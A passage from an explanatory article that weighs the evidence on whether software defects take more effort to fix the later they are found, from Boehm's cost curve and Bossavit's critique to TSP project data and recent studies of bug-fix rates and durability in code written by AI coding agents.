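A chart of costs from one anti-missile project had become a chart of defects across the industry. Bossavit adds that Lewis had grouped all changes together, so nobody could have worked out how much of the money went to fixing defects. The amounts were also more than thirty years old, and Bossavit estimates that $977 in 1977 was worth about $3,265 in 2010.

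The ratio of 100 depends entirely on the last bar, which Bossavit believes Cigital made up. The equivalent figure in the earlier report, $14,655, is exactly 15 times $977. That report's figures for the first and second phases are one fifth and one half of $977, to the nearest dollar. These three figures therefore look calculated from assumed ratios, not measured. The two figures that the report took from Wolverton differ by a factor of only 7.3.

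The eighth edition of the textbook apparently dropped the chart without a retraction, but copies kept spreading. One infographic misprinted $977 as $937, and a book on PHP programming then credited the $937 to Boehm and Basili.

### Bossavit's critique and the replies

In his book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, Bossavit argues that software engineers treat it as an established fact that defects cost more to fix later, even though the evidence is old, hard to find and often misquoted.

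*Diseased disciplines* gives another example, a 1999 conference presentation by Robert Grady. Authors who cite Grady usually show a chart in which a requirements defect costs more to fix the later it is found. Grady's own chart covers defects found after release, and the cost of fixing them varies with the phase in which the mistake was made. Specification mistakes cost the most, and coding mistakes cost less. The chart compares kinds of mistake, so it can't show how the cost of fixing one kind changes when it is found later. Grady had also written in 1989 that his study had not accurately recorded repair times, so he used averages from other studies.

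Boehm's publications support much of this critique. The data points are missing, the sources are inconsistent, and the dollar figures credited to Boehm and Basili are not in their article. But Boehm had published the flatter line for small projects by 1981, and he and Basili gave the ratio of 5 to 1 in 2001. Many people who quoted him left out these limits, and he sometimes did too. In the text of his 1983 article, he wrote that errors cost more the longer a team waits, "by a long shot", without mentioning that the increase was smaller in small projects.

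Peter Ladkin, who works on the safety of computer systems, accepts that the claim is unproven but objects to dismissing it. In *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (2018), he argues that managers have to decide using rough numbers, and that a rough ratio is better than none. He thinks the true factor is unlikely to be 1 and equally unlikely to be 100,000. He also thinks Boehm was careful about the limits of his data.

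Ladkin is right that a badly cited claim may still be true. Bossavit's search shows that the familiar numbers are weak evidence, but it does not measure what repairs cost. Still, a rough ratio is useful only if it is accurate enough for the decision. Suppose an early review takes 20 hours and finds one defect that a developer can fix in an hour. If the same repair would take 5 hours after release, the review saves 4 hours of repair, which does not justify the 20 hours on repair time alone. If the repair would take 100 hours, the review saves 99. The published ratios vary too widely to show whether a review like this is worthwhile.

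In a comment on Bossavit's essay, Derek Jones, who studies data on software development, wrote that people often assume one ratio applies everywhere. He thinks very large ratios probably do occur in some situations, and that researchers need data from many kinds of organisation. Bossavit replied that more data would not help if researchers kept dividing total costs by the number of defects and averaging the results across companies that work in completely different ways.

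Later measurements are mixed. Menzies and colleagues found no consistent increase in 171 projects, while *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (The Shape of Code, 2021) reports a general upward trend in one safety-critical software project.

### Why the cost might rise with delay

The main argument for rising costs is that later work builds on an early mistake, so a team that corrects it late also has to rework and retest everything it has produced since. Menzies and colleagues quote the software writer Steve McConnell, who argues that changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user documentation. Boehm gave the same explanation in 1983.

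Ladkin describes this as a chain of multiplications. One change in requirements causes several changes in the design, each of which causes several changes in the code, each of which causes several changes in the tests. As a first approximation, he suggests using the same factor for every step, and he recalls that Boehm estimated it at 4.6. One change in requirements would then cause 4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6, or about 97, changes in the tests, which is close to the claimed 100.

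By the same reasoning, the increase should be much smaller for mistakes made later. A design mistake passes through two steps and causes about 21 changes to tests, while a coding mistake passes through one step and causes fewer than five. The factors are guesses, but the argument gives a reason to expect requirements mistakes to become much more expensive to fix than coding mistakes.

The multiplication also depends on how much work people build on the error, not on how much time passes. Suppose other developers at the web shop had copied the refund function's division by 100 into the programs for tax reports and gift cards. The shop would have to repair three programs instead of one. If nobody had built on the function, the correction could be as small after two years as after a week. A commenter on *Diseased disciplines* similarly argues that an error inside a function that adds up a list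 of numbers need not affect the design of any other code.

Forgetting is a second reason to expect late fixes to cost more. Boehm's 1979 paper quotes a developer whose team was still trying to connect two programs when it began to forget exactly what its own code did. A developer who finds a mistake on the day they made it still remembers what they intended. After a year, they may have to reread the code, or someone else may have to fix it, as happened with most of the kernel bugs in Qu's data. But forgetting probably can't keep multiplying the cost, because once nobody remembers the code, further delay makes little difference unless documents also disappear or the surrounding software changes.

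Late repairs can also require more people to act. In the large projects Boehm described, a design document was easy to change until its formal review, but afterward representatives of all the parties concerned had to approve every change. Boehm noted in 1979 that once software is in use, people develop ways of working around its faults, and these habits are extremely hard to change. If the web shop's accountant had begun to correct yen refunds by hand, for example, the shop would have to stop those corrections when it installed the fix, or it would pay some customers twice.

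How much these reasons matter depends on how people work. Menzies and colleagues point out that the first reports of the effect date from when programmers used punched cards and could not work with a computer interactively. Modern tools let developers find and change related code much faster, but an organisation that installs software on thousands of separate machines may still face long approvals and expensive updates.

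The former ICL employee who replied to Bossavit thought it obvious that defects cost more after release. He added up the costs of harm to users, a support team, the repair and checking the repair. This is a reasonable argument about total cost, but it is mostly about damage and support, not repair effort.

Old defects could take more work to fix on average for reasons other than the delay. The commenter on *Diseased disciplines* suggests that mistakes in complicated code both stay hidden longer and take more work to fix. Race conditions are a likely example, since one might take just as long to fix the day after it was introduced. To measure the effect of delay, researchers would have to compare similar defects found at different times.

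## Does a defect take more effort to fix the later it is found?

In the largest public dataset, defects that developers found late in a project typically took up to three times as much working time to fix as those they found early, and often hardly any more. The dataset only covers defects found before release. Some companies have reported that fixing defects after release takes more than 100 times as much working time, but they did not publish their data.

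### How 171 projects recorded their repairs

Menzies and colleagues tested the delayed issue effect on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The projects included banking systems, web portals, medical devices and aviation software, mostly in the United States and Mexico. All of them used the Team Software Process (TSP), a method of planning and tracking work from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Teams that use TSP agree to give the SEI their records for research, and by November 2014 its database held 212 projects and 47,376 defect records. The researchers say they dropped 41 projects with fewer than 30 defects, but their summary of the other 171 shows a quarter with 28 or fewer.

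Developers timed their work with a stopwatch program that left out interruptions. For each defect, they recorded the phases in which it was introduced and removed. TSP teams check requirements, designs and code before testing them. The author reviews the work against a list of their own usual mistakes, and then colleagues inspect it. Four rounds of testing follow: unit tests of single pieces, integration tests of combined pieces, system tests of the whole program, and acceptance tests with users.

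In TSP, a defect is any change needed to make a product correct after its author has finished it. A typing error counts if the author finds it in review, but not if they notice it while still writing. About a quarter of the repairs were simple changes to documentation.

Developers also estimated how long they took to find and fix each defect, but the researchers used a broader measure:

time to fix a defect = total time spent on the task that removed it ÷ number of defects removed in that task

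If three people inspect a design for 30 minutes and find nine defects, they spend 90 minutes of work in total, which counts as 10 minutes per defect. The measure therefore includes the effort of finding defects as well as fixing them.

The records are unusually good for this kind of research. Trained coaches checked them before submission, and the researchers estimate that developers entered more than 90 percent of the time data as they worked rather than from memory.

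### The meaning of "very much more"

Menzies and colleagues count a delayed issue effect only if a late repair takes "very much more" effort, which they define as more than the repairs in all earlier phases combined. If a repair takes 10 minutes in each of the requirements, design and coding phases, it would have to take more than 30 minutes in testing.

If effort grows by the same factor at every phase, that factor must be at least 2 to keep meeting this condition. Boehm's steep line meets it, rising by a factor of about 2.5 per phase. His 5 to 1 ratio for small systems is too low, because it works out to about 1.4 per phase over five steps. A dataset could therefore contradict the effect as defined here even if late fixes took five times as much effort as early ones.

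The statistical test was less demanding, because it looked for any clear difference between phases. The researchers took all the defects introduced in one phase, grouped them by the phase in which developers removed them, and left out groups with fewer than 30 defects. They then applied a method called Scott-Knott:

1. Divide the groups into two sets so that the difference between the sets is as large as possible.
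2. Resample the data many times to check, with 99 percent confidence, that the difference is not due to chance.
3. Check that the difference is not trivial. If you pick one repair at random from each set, the one from the slower set must take longer at least 60 percent of the time. With no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.
4. If the sets pass both checks, give them different ranks and try to divide each one again. Otherwise, give all the groups the same rank.

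An equal rank does not mean equal effort. A small increase can be real and still fail the check in step 3.

### The results by phase

The table gives the median time, in minutes, to fix a defect, with the 90th percentile in brackets. A dash means there were too few defects to compare.

| Phase of introduction | Earliest review or inspection | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
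|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 (32) | 12 (45) | 15 (63) | 11 (46) | – |
| Planning | 8 (35) | 24 (53) | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 (42) | 10 (40) | 33 (95) | 24 (126) | – |
| Design | 11 (37) | 11 (41) | 17 (75) | 13 (40) | 14 (44) |
| Code | 10 (35) | 12 (45) | 14 (58) | 13 (47) | 16 (60) |

Only one group received a different rank from the others. Planning mistakes found in unit tests took a median of 24 minutes to fix, three times as long as those found in a requirements review. No increase in the table is close to hundredfold. The median also doesn't rise steadily, since it is lower in system tests than in integration tests in every row that has both.

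Menzies and colleagues conclude that the data hold "no trace" of the effect. That is true of the effect as they define it, but the table shows that coding mistakes took longer to fix when they were found in any kind of test than in code review, and 60 percent longer when found in acceptance tests.

The study's evidence is weakest for requirements mistakes, which Boehm's claim was largely about. Nine out of ten of those found in requirements reviews took 42 minutes or less to fix. At least a quarter of those found in system tests must have taken 108 minutes or more, because the middle half of their repair times covered a range of 108 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for those found in requirements reviews. The statistical test still gave both groups the same rank, possibly because the system-test group was small.

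The published figures could also miss rare but very slow repairs. Suppose one late repair in 20 took an extra 100 hours. The average would rise by five hours, but the median and the 90th percentile would barely move. The researchers argue that such cases would appear in the upper percentiles if they were common, but they would have to make up about a tenth of all repairs to affect the 90th percentile. Dividing a task's time equally among its defects also hides one slow repair among several quick ones.

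The researchers also looked for steep growth in particular kinds of project. Their two largest subsets contained only 17 and 12 projects, and repair times varied too much for them to tell whether large or safety-critical projects behave differently. When discussing the study's limits, they give the largest increase as "2.16 to 4.37", which matches none of the ratios in their tables.

### What the projects cannot show about late discovery

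Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain no defects found after delivery, but they argue that the charts behind the traditional claim already rise steeply before then, in one version 40-fold by acceptance testing. If those charts were right, a large increase should have appeared in the 171 projects. This is a good argument against a smooth rise through every phase, but it does not rule out a jump at release, when the program starts to hold real customers' data and other people's software starts to depend on it.

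Many engineers believe in such an increase. Menzies and colleagues surveyed the opinions of professional developers recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They tested the developers' basic knowledge first. Of 11 common claims about software engineering, these developers agreed most with the claim that requirements errors are most expensive in production, though only 16 of them rated it. The survey also included researchers from the committees of two conferences, and those who disagreed with the claim mostly said that the cost depends on how a team works and how adaptable its system is. Wilson found the exponential curve in all four of the undergraduate textbooks he still owned. The project data end before production, so they cannot refute the claim about requirements errors.

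The projects were also short. In the study's summary table, the median length is 61 days, though the text gives 46, and three-quarters of the projects lasted no more than 118 days. By comparison, half of the bugs in the Linux kernel lasted longer than about eight months. The study measures delay in phases, and a defect could pass through all of them in two months. A team could build on a mistake in that time, but everyone would be unlikely to forget the code.

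The mix of projects also changes from one phase to the next. Menzies and colleagues list the first and last phases of 148 projects, and only 36 ran from requirements to system test. If those 36 were larger or more complicated than the rest, requirements mistakes found in system test could take longer to fix for that reason alone.

### Did the Team Software Process flatten the curve?

Nichols and Shull, two of the four researchers, worked for the SEI, which promotes TSP, and part of the funding came from TSP Licensing. The article discloses both. It is unclear which result would have suited them. The SEI could present a flat curve as a success for TSP, but TSP's reviews and inspections are easier to sell if defects take more effort to fix later.

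A more serious problem is that TSP may have prevented the growth in effort. TSP teams check their work twice before testing it, and they removed 44 percent of their defects before coding began. The researchers first argue that TSP mainly improves record-keeping and could not have eliminated such a supposedly widespread effect, but they later describe reducing risk as its primary purpose and do not claim that their findings apply to teams that don't use it. The later, more cautious position is easier to defend because the study has no comparison group of similar teams working without TSP.

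Still, the steep increase did not occur in 171 real projects. This suggests that a hundredfold rise is not inevitable for a team that works carefully, though a careless team might still see one.

### Older reports of steep and slight growth

Among the earlier reports of steep growth that Menzies and colleagues reviewed, Walter Baziuk's from 1995 comes closest to testing for a jump at release. He reported that at Nortel, a maker of telephone equipment, patching software that customers were already using cost exponentially more than fixing it during system testing. The cost of a patch may include delivering and installing it, which is not repair effort.

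The highest ratios come from a series of online workshops on reducing defects. Participants from Toshiba and IBM said that in large projects, repairs after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as repairs early in development. They did not provide the raw data.

In 2004 Stecklein and colleagues published costs for five NASA projects. The costs match Boehm's curve, but they are in money rather than working hours. The article also lists nine sets of ratios as the findings of earlier studies, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's came from real project data. Four of the others were invented examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

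Two further reports are weaker evidence. In 2007, Donald Reifer reported that the effort to fix a defect rose exponentially the later it was found at 19 organisations with the top rating in CMMI, a scheme that grades how well companies manage development. His result seems to rest on a survey of opinions rather than measured repairs. Westland (2002) found that the cost of fixing errors in one project rose exponentially with the project's overall cost, which doesn't measure how late the errors were found.

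Other organisations found little growth. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. Royce studied a million-line missile defence system, apparently the one that Boehm and Basili named as an exception in 2001. Changes to the design took about twice as much effort as changes made during coding and testing, and the effort per fix rose only slowly through those later phases. Boehm attributed this slow rise to the developers' early work on the riskiest parts of the architecture.

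The largest of the older collections, by Willis and colleagues at Hughes Aircraft in 1998, covers more than 66,000 defects. Its tables are partly illegible, but they seem to show that the effort to fix a defect does not always grow exponentially and can fall from one phase to the next.

These reports conflict less than the ratios suggest. Most of the steep increases come from large projects or compare development with the period after delivery. Johnson's figures are for non-critical defects, and Royce's slow rise was within development. Both sets of figures could be right for the software they describe. But none of the underlying data are available, so nobody can check whether each ratio compares the same kind of defect, or even whether "cost" meant hours or money.

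### Seven thousand defects in one project

In a 2021 post on The Shape of Code, Derek Jones plotted the time taken to fix about 7,000 defects in a single safety-critical project. Fix time rose roughly with the square root of phase distance, the number of phases between a defect's introduction and its removal. The next table compares this slow growth with doubling at every phase and with Boehm's steep line, assuming that a repair takes 10 minutes at a distance of one phase.

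| Phase distance | Square root | Doubling | 2.5 times per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| 2 | 14 min | 20 min | 25 min |
| 3 | 17 min | 40 min | 63 min |
| 4 | 20 min | 80 min | 156 min |
| 5 | 22 min | 160 min | 391 min |

Many of the fixes took less than five minutes, because developers of safety-critical software record even tiny mistakes. Jones therefore fitted the curve three times, first counting only fixes that took at least 1 minute, then at least 5, then at least 10. He also had to decide which smaller steps belonged to which phase, and he treated every pair of neighbouring phases as equally far apart. He thinks a better model might change the shape of the curve but would probably still show an upward trend.

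His graph combines mistakes introduced in different phases, which could create part of that trend. A requirements mistake can be five phases old by system testing, but a coding mistake can't, so the longest distances contain only mistakes from the earliest phases. If those mistakes take longer to fix whenever they are found, the curve will rise even if delay makes no difference. Menzies and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the mistakes introduced in each phase separately.

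The project is not an independent check on their study, because its data come from the same SEI repository and from teams that also used TSP (Jones and Nichols, 2021, *The CESAW dataset*). Nichols worked on both collections.

Menzies and colleagues reported no effect and Jones reported a rising trend, but their numbers are similar, and they differ mainly in how large a rise they count as an increase. Jones's curve predicts that a repair four phases away takes twice as long as one a single phase away. In the 171 projects Menzies and colleagues studied, requirements mistakes took 1.8 to 2.5 times as long to fix in system and integration tests as in the first review.

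### Reading the line or chasing the symptom

Some of this growth may come from how people find a defect rather than when. A code reviewer sees the faulty line itself, while a tester sees only a wrong result and has to work back to the cause.

In the refund example, a reviewer who noticed the division by 100 would already know what to change. The accountant knew only that refunds and returned goods did not match, and a developer had to find out why. Finding the cause would have taken much the same work if the accountant had noticed the mismatch on the first day of yen sales.

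Nichols's experience with static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it, fits this explanation. He told Jones that developers found and fixed defects much faster with these tools than they probably would have in testing. The tools make up for the time they take so quickly that they do not slow down initial development.

During a project, reviews come before tests, so the method of detection changes as the delay grows. Later, the two can vary independently. Someone who finds a five-year-old mistake by reading the code may diagnose it in minutes. To separate the effects of method and delay on effort, researchers would have to compare defects of different ages found by the same method.

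### Late defects may be harder from the start

Suppose a program has 80 easy defects that take one hour each to fix and 20 hard ones that take five hours each, no matter when they are found. Reviewers find 70 of the easy defects and 5 of the hard ones. The other 25 are found after release.

| | Found in review | Found after release |
|---|---|---|
| Easy defects (1 hour each) | 70 | 10 |
| Hard defects (5 hours each) | 5 | 15 |
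| Total repair effort | 95 hours | 85 hours |
| Average per defect | 1.3 hours | 3.4 hours |

Defects found late take 2.7 times as long to fix, on average, as those found early, although waiting did not make any defect harder to fix. Finding the hard defects earlier would not save the team much, because each would still take five hours to fix.

Studies can also underestimate the effort that late repairs take, because they count only the defects that somebody repaired. If a late repair would take months, a company may tell users how to avoid the problem and never fix it, so the study leaves that defect out.

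### When fewer defects look more expensive

Capers Jones, an American specialist in software measurement, has long objected to cost per defect as a measure because it penalises good quality. Writing and running tests takes time even if the program is perfect. If a round of testing takes *T* hours, finds *n* defects and each takes *r* hours to repair, then

cost per defect = *T*/*n* + *r*

Two hypothetical teams each spend 40 hours on system testing and two hours on each repair. The careful team has 4 defects left to find, and the careless team has 80.

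| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Repairs | 8 hours | 160 hours |
| Total | 48 hours | 200 hours |
| Cost per defect | 12 hours | 2.5 hours |

The careful team appears to need almost five times as much effort per defect, even though it spent less than a quarter of the time. If it had left no defects, its effort per defect would be undefined. The same bias affects successive rounds of testing within one project, as in the earlier example of a team that found 50 defects and then 5.

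Menzies and colleagues used a measure of this kind, and they concede that it can exaggerate the effort per defect when developers find few defects in a long or slow round of tests. This bias should make late repairs look like more work. They still found little growth in effort, which strengthens their case against the steep curve, and the small increases in their table may be partly an artefact of the measure. However, inspections also take up several people's reading time however few defects they find, so the size of the distortion is unclear.

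TSP records help solve this problem because they include both the total time spent on testing and the time spent finding and fixing each defect. Jones and Nichols explain that subtracting the time spent on defects from the total gives roughly how long testing would have taken if the program had no defects.

### Recent studies count days, not hours

In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 defects that developers fixed after a release with the same number that they caught before release in the same open-source projects. The researchers measured how long each report stayed open.

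| | C and C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Median days to close, before release | 14 | 14 |
| Median days to close, after release | 25 | 28 |
| Median people involved, before release | 2 | 2 |
| Median people involved, after release | 2 | 3 |
| Measures of code change with at least a small difference | 6 of 23 | 2 of 23 |

Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that in C and C++, defects that escape testing are "significantly more expensive to fix". Their data do not justify this, because the time a report stays open is a poor measure of effort. A report can stay open for 25 days while a developer works on it for one hour. The code changes are a better measure, and they differed little between the two groups of defects. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the groups), the largest difference in C and C++ was 0.23.

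How the researchers sorted the defects could also explain part of the extra waiting. They mostly classed a report as post-release if it read like a user's complaint, with steps to reproduce the problem and a description of the user's system. They classed reports that mentioned failing tests or development branches as pre-release. A developer who files a report may already have the fix ready, and in C and C++ the most common time to close a pre-release report was zero days. A user's report has to wait until a developer reads it and reproduces the problem.

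The most common time to close a post-release report in C and C++ was 84 days. Half closed within 25 days, so the peak at exactly 84 may come from somebody closing many reports together.

The study does support the suspicion that late-found defects differ from others. The clearest difference was that post-release defects were in older code. The difference was large in C and C++ (0.63 on the same scale) and medium in Java. Some of it is unavoidable, because code has to exist for a while before a release can contain it. But if nobody remembers the old code well, its age could itself make repairs slower.

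Other recent work confirms that waiting time reflects more than difficulty. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) examines 1,672 resolved issues from Apache projects. Their mean resolution time was 10.7 times the median, and issues took longer when more of them were waiting. The number waiting closely followed the arrival rate of new issues multiplied by the average time each stayed open. This relationship holds for any steady queue, so it cannot show what caused the delays, but a short repair can take weeks when a team is busy.

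Bai and colleagues found that the median time from first crash to fix in the Linux kernel was 212 days for the code that runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel, and 6 days for one of the kernel's input and output systems. They suggest that fixes take longer in parts of the kernel that need more exacting repairs or coordination among many drivers, and less time in parts that tend to have a single responsive maintainer or self-contained repairs.

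### Kent Beck's flat curve

Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, argued in 2000 that newer ways of working could keep the cost of changes from rising steeply over time. Under his method, teams release small changes often, write automated tests for everything and continually tidy the design. The tests quickly show whether a change has broken something, and a simple design limits how many places need changing. If this works, a team can safely put off decisions until it knows more.

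The argument is plausible, but Menzies and colleagues found relatively little data on whether such methods reduce the cost of late changes. They mention one contrary account, by Elssamadisy and Schalliol, of a three-year Extreme Programming project with 50 people and 500,000 lines of code. The cost of reworking the program rose as it grew, but Elssamadisy and Schalliol gave no figures that others could check.

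The 171 projects are consistent with Beck's prediction but do not confirm it. Many teams were small and met at least weekly, as he would have advised, but the researchers did not ask which teams used methods like his. TSP also relies on formal inspections and detailed records, which Extreme Programming largely avoids. Menzies and colleagues offer better methods and better tools only as possible explanations for their results. Another is that steep growth occurs mainly in very large systems.

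The developers on Royce's missile defence project settled the riskiest design decisions early, whereas Beck advised teams to keep revising the design. The project suggests that late changes can take little effort under its approach too. Both approaches are meant to keep a change in one part of a program from forcing changes in many others, and limiting changes in this way may matter more than which approach a team chooses.

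### The form of the claim that survives

The evidence contradicts the general rule that repair effort multiplies at every phase. The increases in the 171 projects were far too small to fit that rule, and a single large dataset is enough to show that it is not universal.

The data suggest that developers tend to spend somewhat more time on a mistake when they find it in testing rather than in review. The increase was between 20 and 60 percent for coding mistakes, and the time roughly doubled for requirements mistakes that lasted until integration or system testing. Much of this may be due to harder defects, less direct ways of finding them and the fixed time testing takes, so the effect of delay alone could be smaller.

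Defects found after release may take much more effort to fix, but this is unproven. A large increase is most likely for requirements and design mistakes, because more later work tends to build on them. On The Shape of Code, Jones points out that an update becomes extremely expensive if customers have to send a device back to the manufacturer. The total cost of a late fix can then be hundreds of times higher, even if correcting the code takes the developer no longer.

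None of these studies measures how the working time needed to fix a defect changes when it stays hidden for years. Ratios such as 100 to 1 come from other kinds of defect and often reflect costs other than the repair itself, so they don't show that a two-year-old coding mistake takes 100 times as long to repair as a new one.

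## How soon do defects in agent-written code come to light?

Agent-written code is too new for anyone to know how long its defects stay hidden. Researchers have followed it for at most about a year after merging, and they have counted rewritten lines, bug fixes and warnings rather than measuring how long defects take to find. In one large comparison, bug fixes changed 4.0 percent of agent-written lines and 2.7 percent of human-written lines within 180 days, but other studies found no reliable difference.

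### Lines, warnings and defects

Project histories don't record whether a person or an AI wrote each line, so researchers rely on traces that coding agents leave, such as a note in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Code without such a trace counts as human, even if its author pasted it from a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 supposedly human changes and estimated that an AI tool had written the code or the description in 5.5 percent of them. Such mislabelling tends to make agent-written and human-written code look more alike than they are.

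The studies also count different events. Suppose an agent had written the web shop's refund function. A developer who later renamed a variable in it would have rewritten an agent's line without finding a defect. The accountant's discovery on 10 January 2022 would not appear in the data, because it changed no code. The repair on 17 January would count as a bug fix. A static-analysis tool would probably never have warned about the function, because dividing by 100 is valid code.

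### Bug fixes in 182 projects

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They chose active projects that had used agents in at least three months. The average project had about 1,860 human commits and 170 that an agent had written or helped to write.

For each line a commit added, the study looked for a later commit that changed or deleted it. It sorted those later commits by purpose, using file types and words in the commit messages, and used a language model for unclear cases. It focused mainly on corrective maintenance, which covers bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (commits that undo an earlier change).

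The hazard ratios in the table compare agent-written lines with human-written lines in the same project. The 95 percent interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Later change | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

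Overall, agent-written lines were not clearly more likely to change than human-written ones. By the end of the study, 76 percent of agent-written lines and 66 percent of human-written lines were unchanged, but the agent-written lines were newer on average, so they had had less time to change.

The difference in bug fixes, 4.0 versus 2.7 percent, amounts to 13 extra lines in every 1,000. The interval is wide, so the true increase in the rate of corrective changes could be as small as 5 percent or more than 100 percent.

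The extra bug fixes seem to come soon after merging. The gap between the two groups opened almost immediately, and both then accumulated fixes at roughly the same pace. This timing is uncertain, because Xia and Miller found no clear change in the hazard ratio for corrective changes between the first 21 days and the later period.

These percentages count lines rather than defects, so a fix that replaces a 100-line function counts 100 times, and a fix that only adds a forgotten check does not count. In the Linux kernel, about 17 percent of tagged fixes removed no lines. If agents forget checks more often than people do, the comparison understates the difference between them.

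Xia and Miller also followed the projects month by month. When the share of agent-written code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8 percent higher. That would raise a corrective share of 20 percent to about 21 percent. The increase was just as large among commits made by people, so people did some of the extra fixing themselves. However, project growth could explain both increases, because a growing project may use agents more and also attract users who report more bugs.

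### More defects or faster discovery?

A higher rate of bug fixes could mean that agents introduce more defects, or that people find and fix agents' defects sooner. The next table shows two hypothetical explanations for the same number of fixes.

| | Human code | Agent code, defects found sooner | Agent code, more defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at merge | 100 | 100 | 148 |
| Fixed within 180 days | 27 | 40 | 40 |
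| Still in the code | 73 | 60 | 108 |

Both versions of the agent code have about 1.5 times as many fixes as the human code, but one has fewer hidden defects than the human code and the other has almost 50% more. The data on fixes are therefore not enough to tell which version has more hidden defects.

Defects in agent-written code could plausibly be found sooner. Developers may distrust the code and test it more thoroughly. Agents may also return to their own recent work, and they made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines.

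Some early changes to agent-written code continue the original work rather than fix a newly found defect. Rahman and colleagues studied Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so 2.8 days after the merge. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 continued the original work or were the next step in a series of similar changes. GitHub Copilot's changes to its own code came after a median of 42 days, and 14 of 20 sampled changes were separate maintenance.

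### Projects that merge without review

The effect of agent authorship varied greatly between projects. Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and tested six characteristics that might explain the variation. The hazard ratio had a statistically significant association with only one of them, the share of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) that nobody had reviewed.

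The hazard ratio was about 6 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that went unreviewed. The model would predict a ratio 1.75 times as high for a project that reviewed nothing as for one that reviewed everything, with an interval from 1.01 to 3.04.

This does not prove that skipping review causes defects. The ratio counts every change to a line, including new features and tidying as well as bug fixes. The review measure combines human and agent pull requests, so it does not show whether the unreviewed changes were the ones people later rewrote.

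Review can also move corrections from after the merge to before it. If an agent rewrites 30 lines before the merge because a reviewer asked it to, the study's data don't include the old version. In a project without review, a developer might merge the same code and correct those 30 lines the next day. The study would then count 30 changed lines, even though the finished code could be identical.

Projects that skip review probably differ in other ways. A lone developer trying out ideas may merge everything without review, give the agent the most experimental work and discard much of it within weeks. Requiring review would not necessarily make that code last longer.

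The statistical evidence is also thin. The six characteristics together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects, and the researchers chose them after exploring the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. They suggest that weak testing and missing review are associated with hazard ratios in the same direction, but projects in which tests made up more of the changed files had higher hazard ratios, the opposite of what they had predicted. That association was not statistically significant either.

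Review before merging may still prevent defects. A fair test would have to compare similar changes by the same agents, with and without review, and count the defects found later.

### 88 analyses of the same code

Rahman and colleagues examined how much such results depend on the method. They used 854,139 lines of code that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects. Agents produced 1,470 of the pull requests, and people produced the other 1,332. All of the code was merged before August 2025, and the researchers followed it until the end of December, so they tracked every line for at least five months.

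The researchers separated Devin from four agents that developers supervise more closely: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. They ran 44 analyses for each group, half of which compared code across all projects and half only within the same project. They also varied how they tracked lines, what counted as a change, and whether each line or each pull request carried equal weight.

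Lines written by supervised agents lasted significantly longer than human-written lines in 24 of the 44 analyses. There was no clear difference in 19, and in one the agents' lines changed sooner. When the researchers shuffled the authorship labels at random, they rarely found agents' lines lasting longer in so many analyses. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human-written lines in the same projects.

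The result for Devin depended on the method used to calculate uncertainty. The table covers the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across all projects.

| Assumption about the lines | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is independent | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Lines from one pull request may change together | 9 | 13 | 0 |
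| Lines from one project may change together | 3 | 18 | 1 |

The last assumption is the most realistic. A team that deletes a folder containing 5,000 lines makes one decision, but an analysis that treats lines as independent counts it as 5,000 separate pieces of evidence. In the main analysis of Devin's lines, this made the interval around the hazard ratio about 50 times too narrow. When the researchers allowed for lines changing together within a project, three analyses still showed Devin's code changing sooner, but shuffling the labels often produced as many such results.

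Within the same projects, none of the 22 analyses showed a difference in durability between Devin's code and human code. This is weak evidence that the two are equally durable, because only 31 projects contained both, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about threefold.

A single pull request could also change the estimate. One of Devin's pull requests, to a project called pdfme, added 36,537 lines, or 42 percent of all Devin's lines in the data, and fewer than 5 percent of those lines changed. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally and 1.19 when every pull request did.

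A line of code may stay unchanged for longer because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong. The stability of code from supervised agents therefore gives little information about hidden defects.

### How to recognise a fix

Xia and Miller's bug-fix result is less affected by the problem of lines changing together, because they compared code within projects and allowed for this dependence when calculating their intervals. It still depends on which later commits count as fixes.

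A commit labelled "fix" may not repair a defect. One titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" changed 128 lines that Devin had written, but for 111 of them it changed only formatting, names or constant values. A program that searches for "fix" would record 128 corrected lines, although the commit was meant to make the code follow the project's style rules. Two of three language models correctly classified the commit as not mainly a defect repair.

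Rahman and colleagues tested both ways of labelling on 618 commits that a researcher had classified by hand. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models scored about 0.7, close to the 0.68 between two people.

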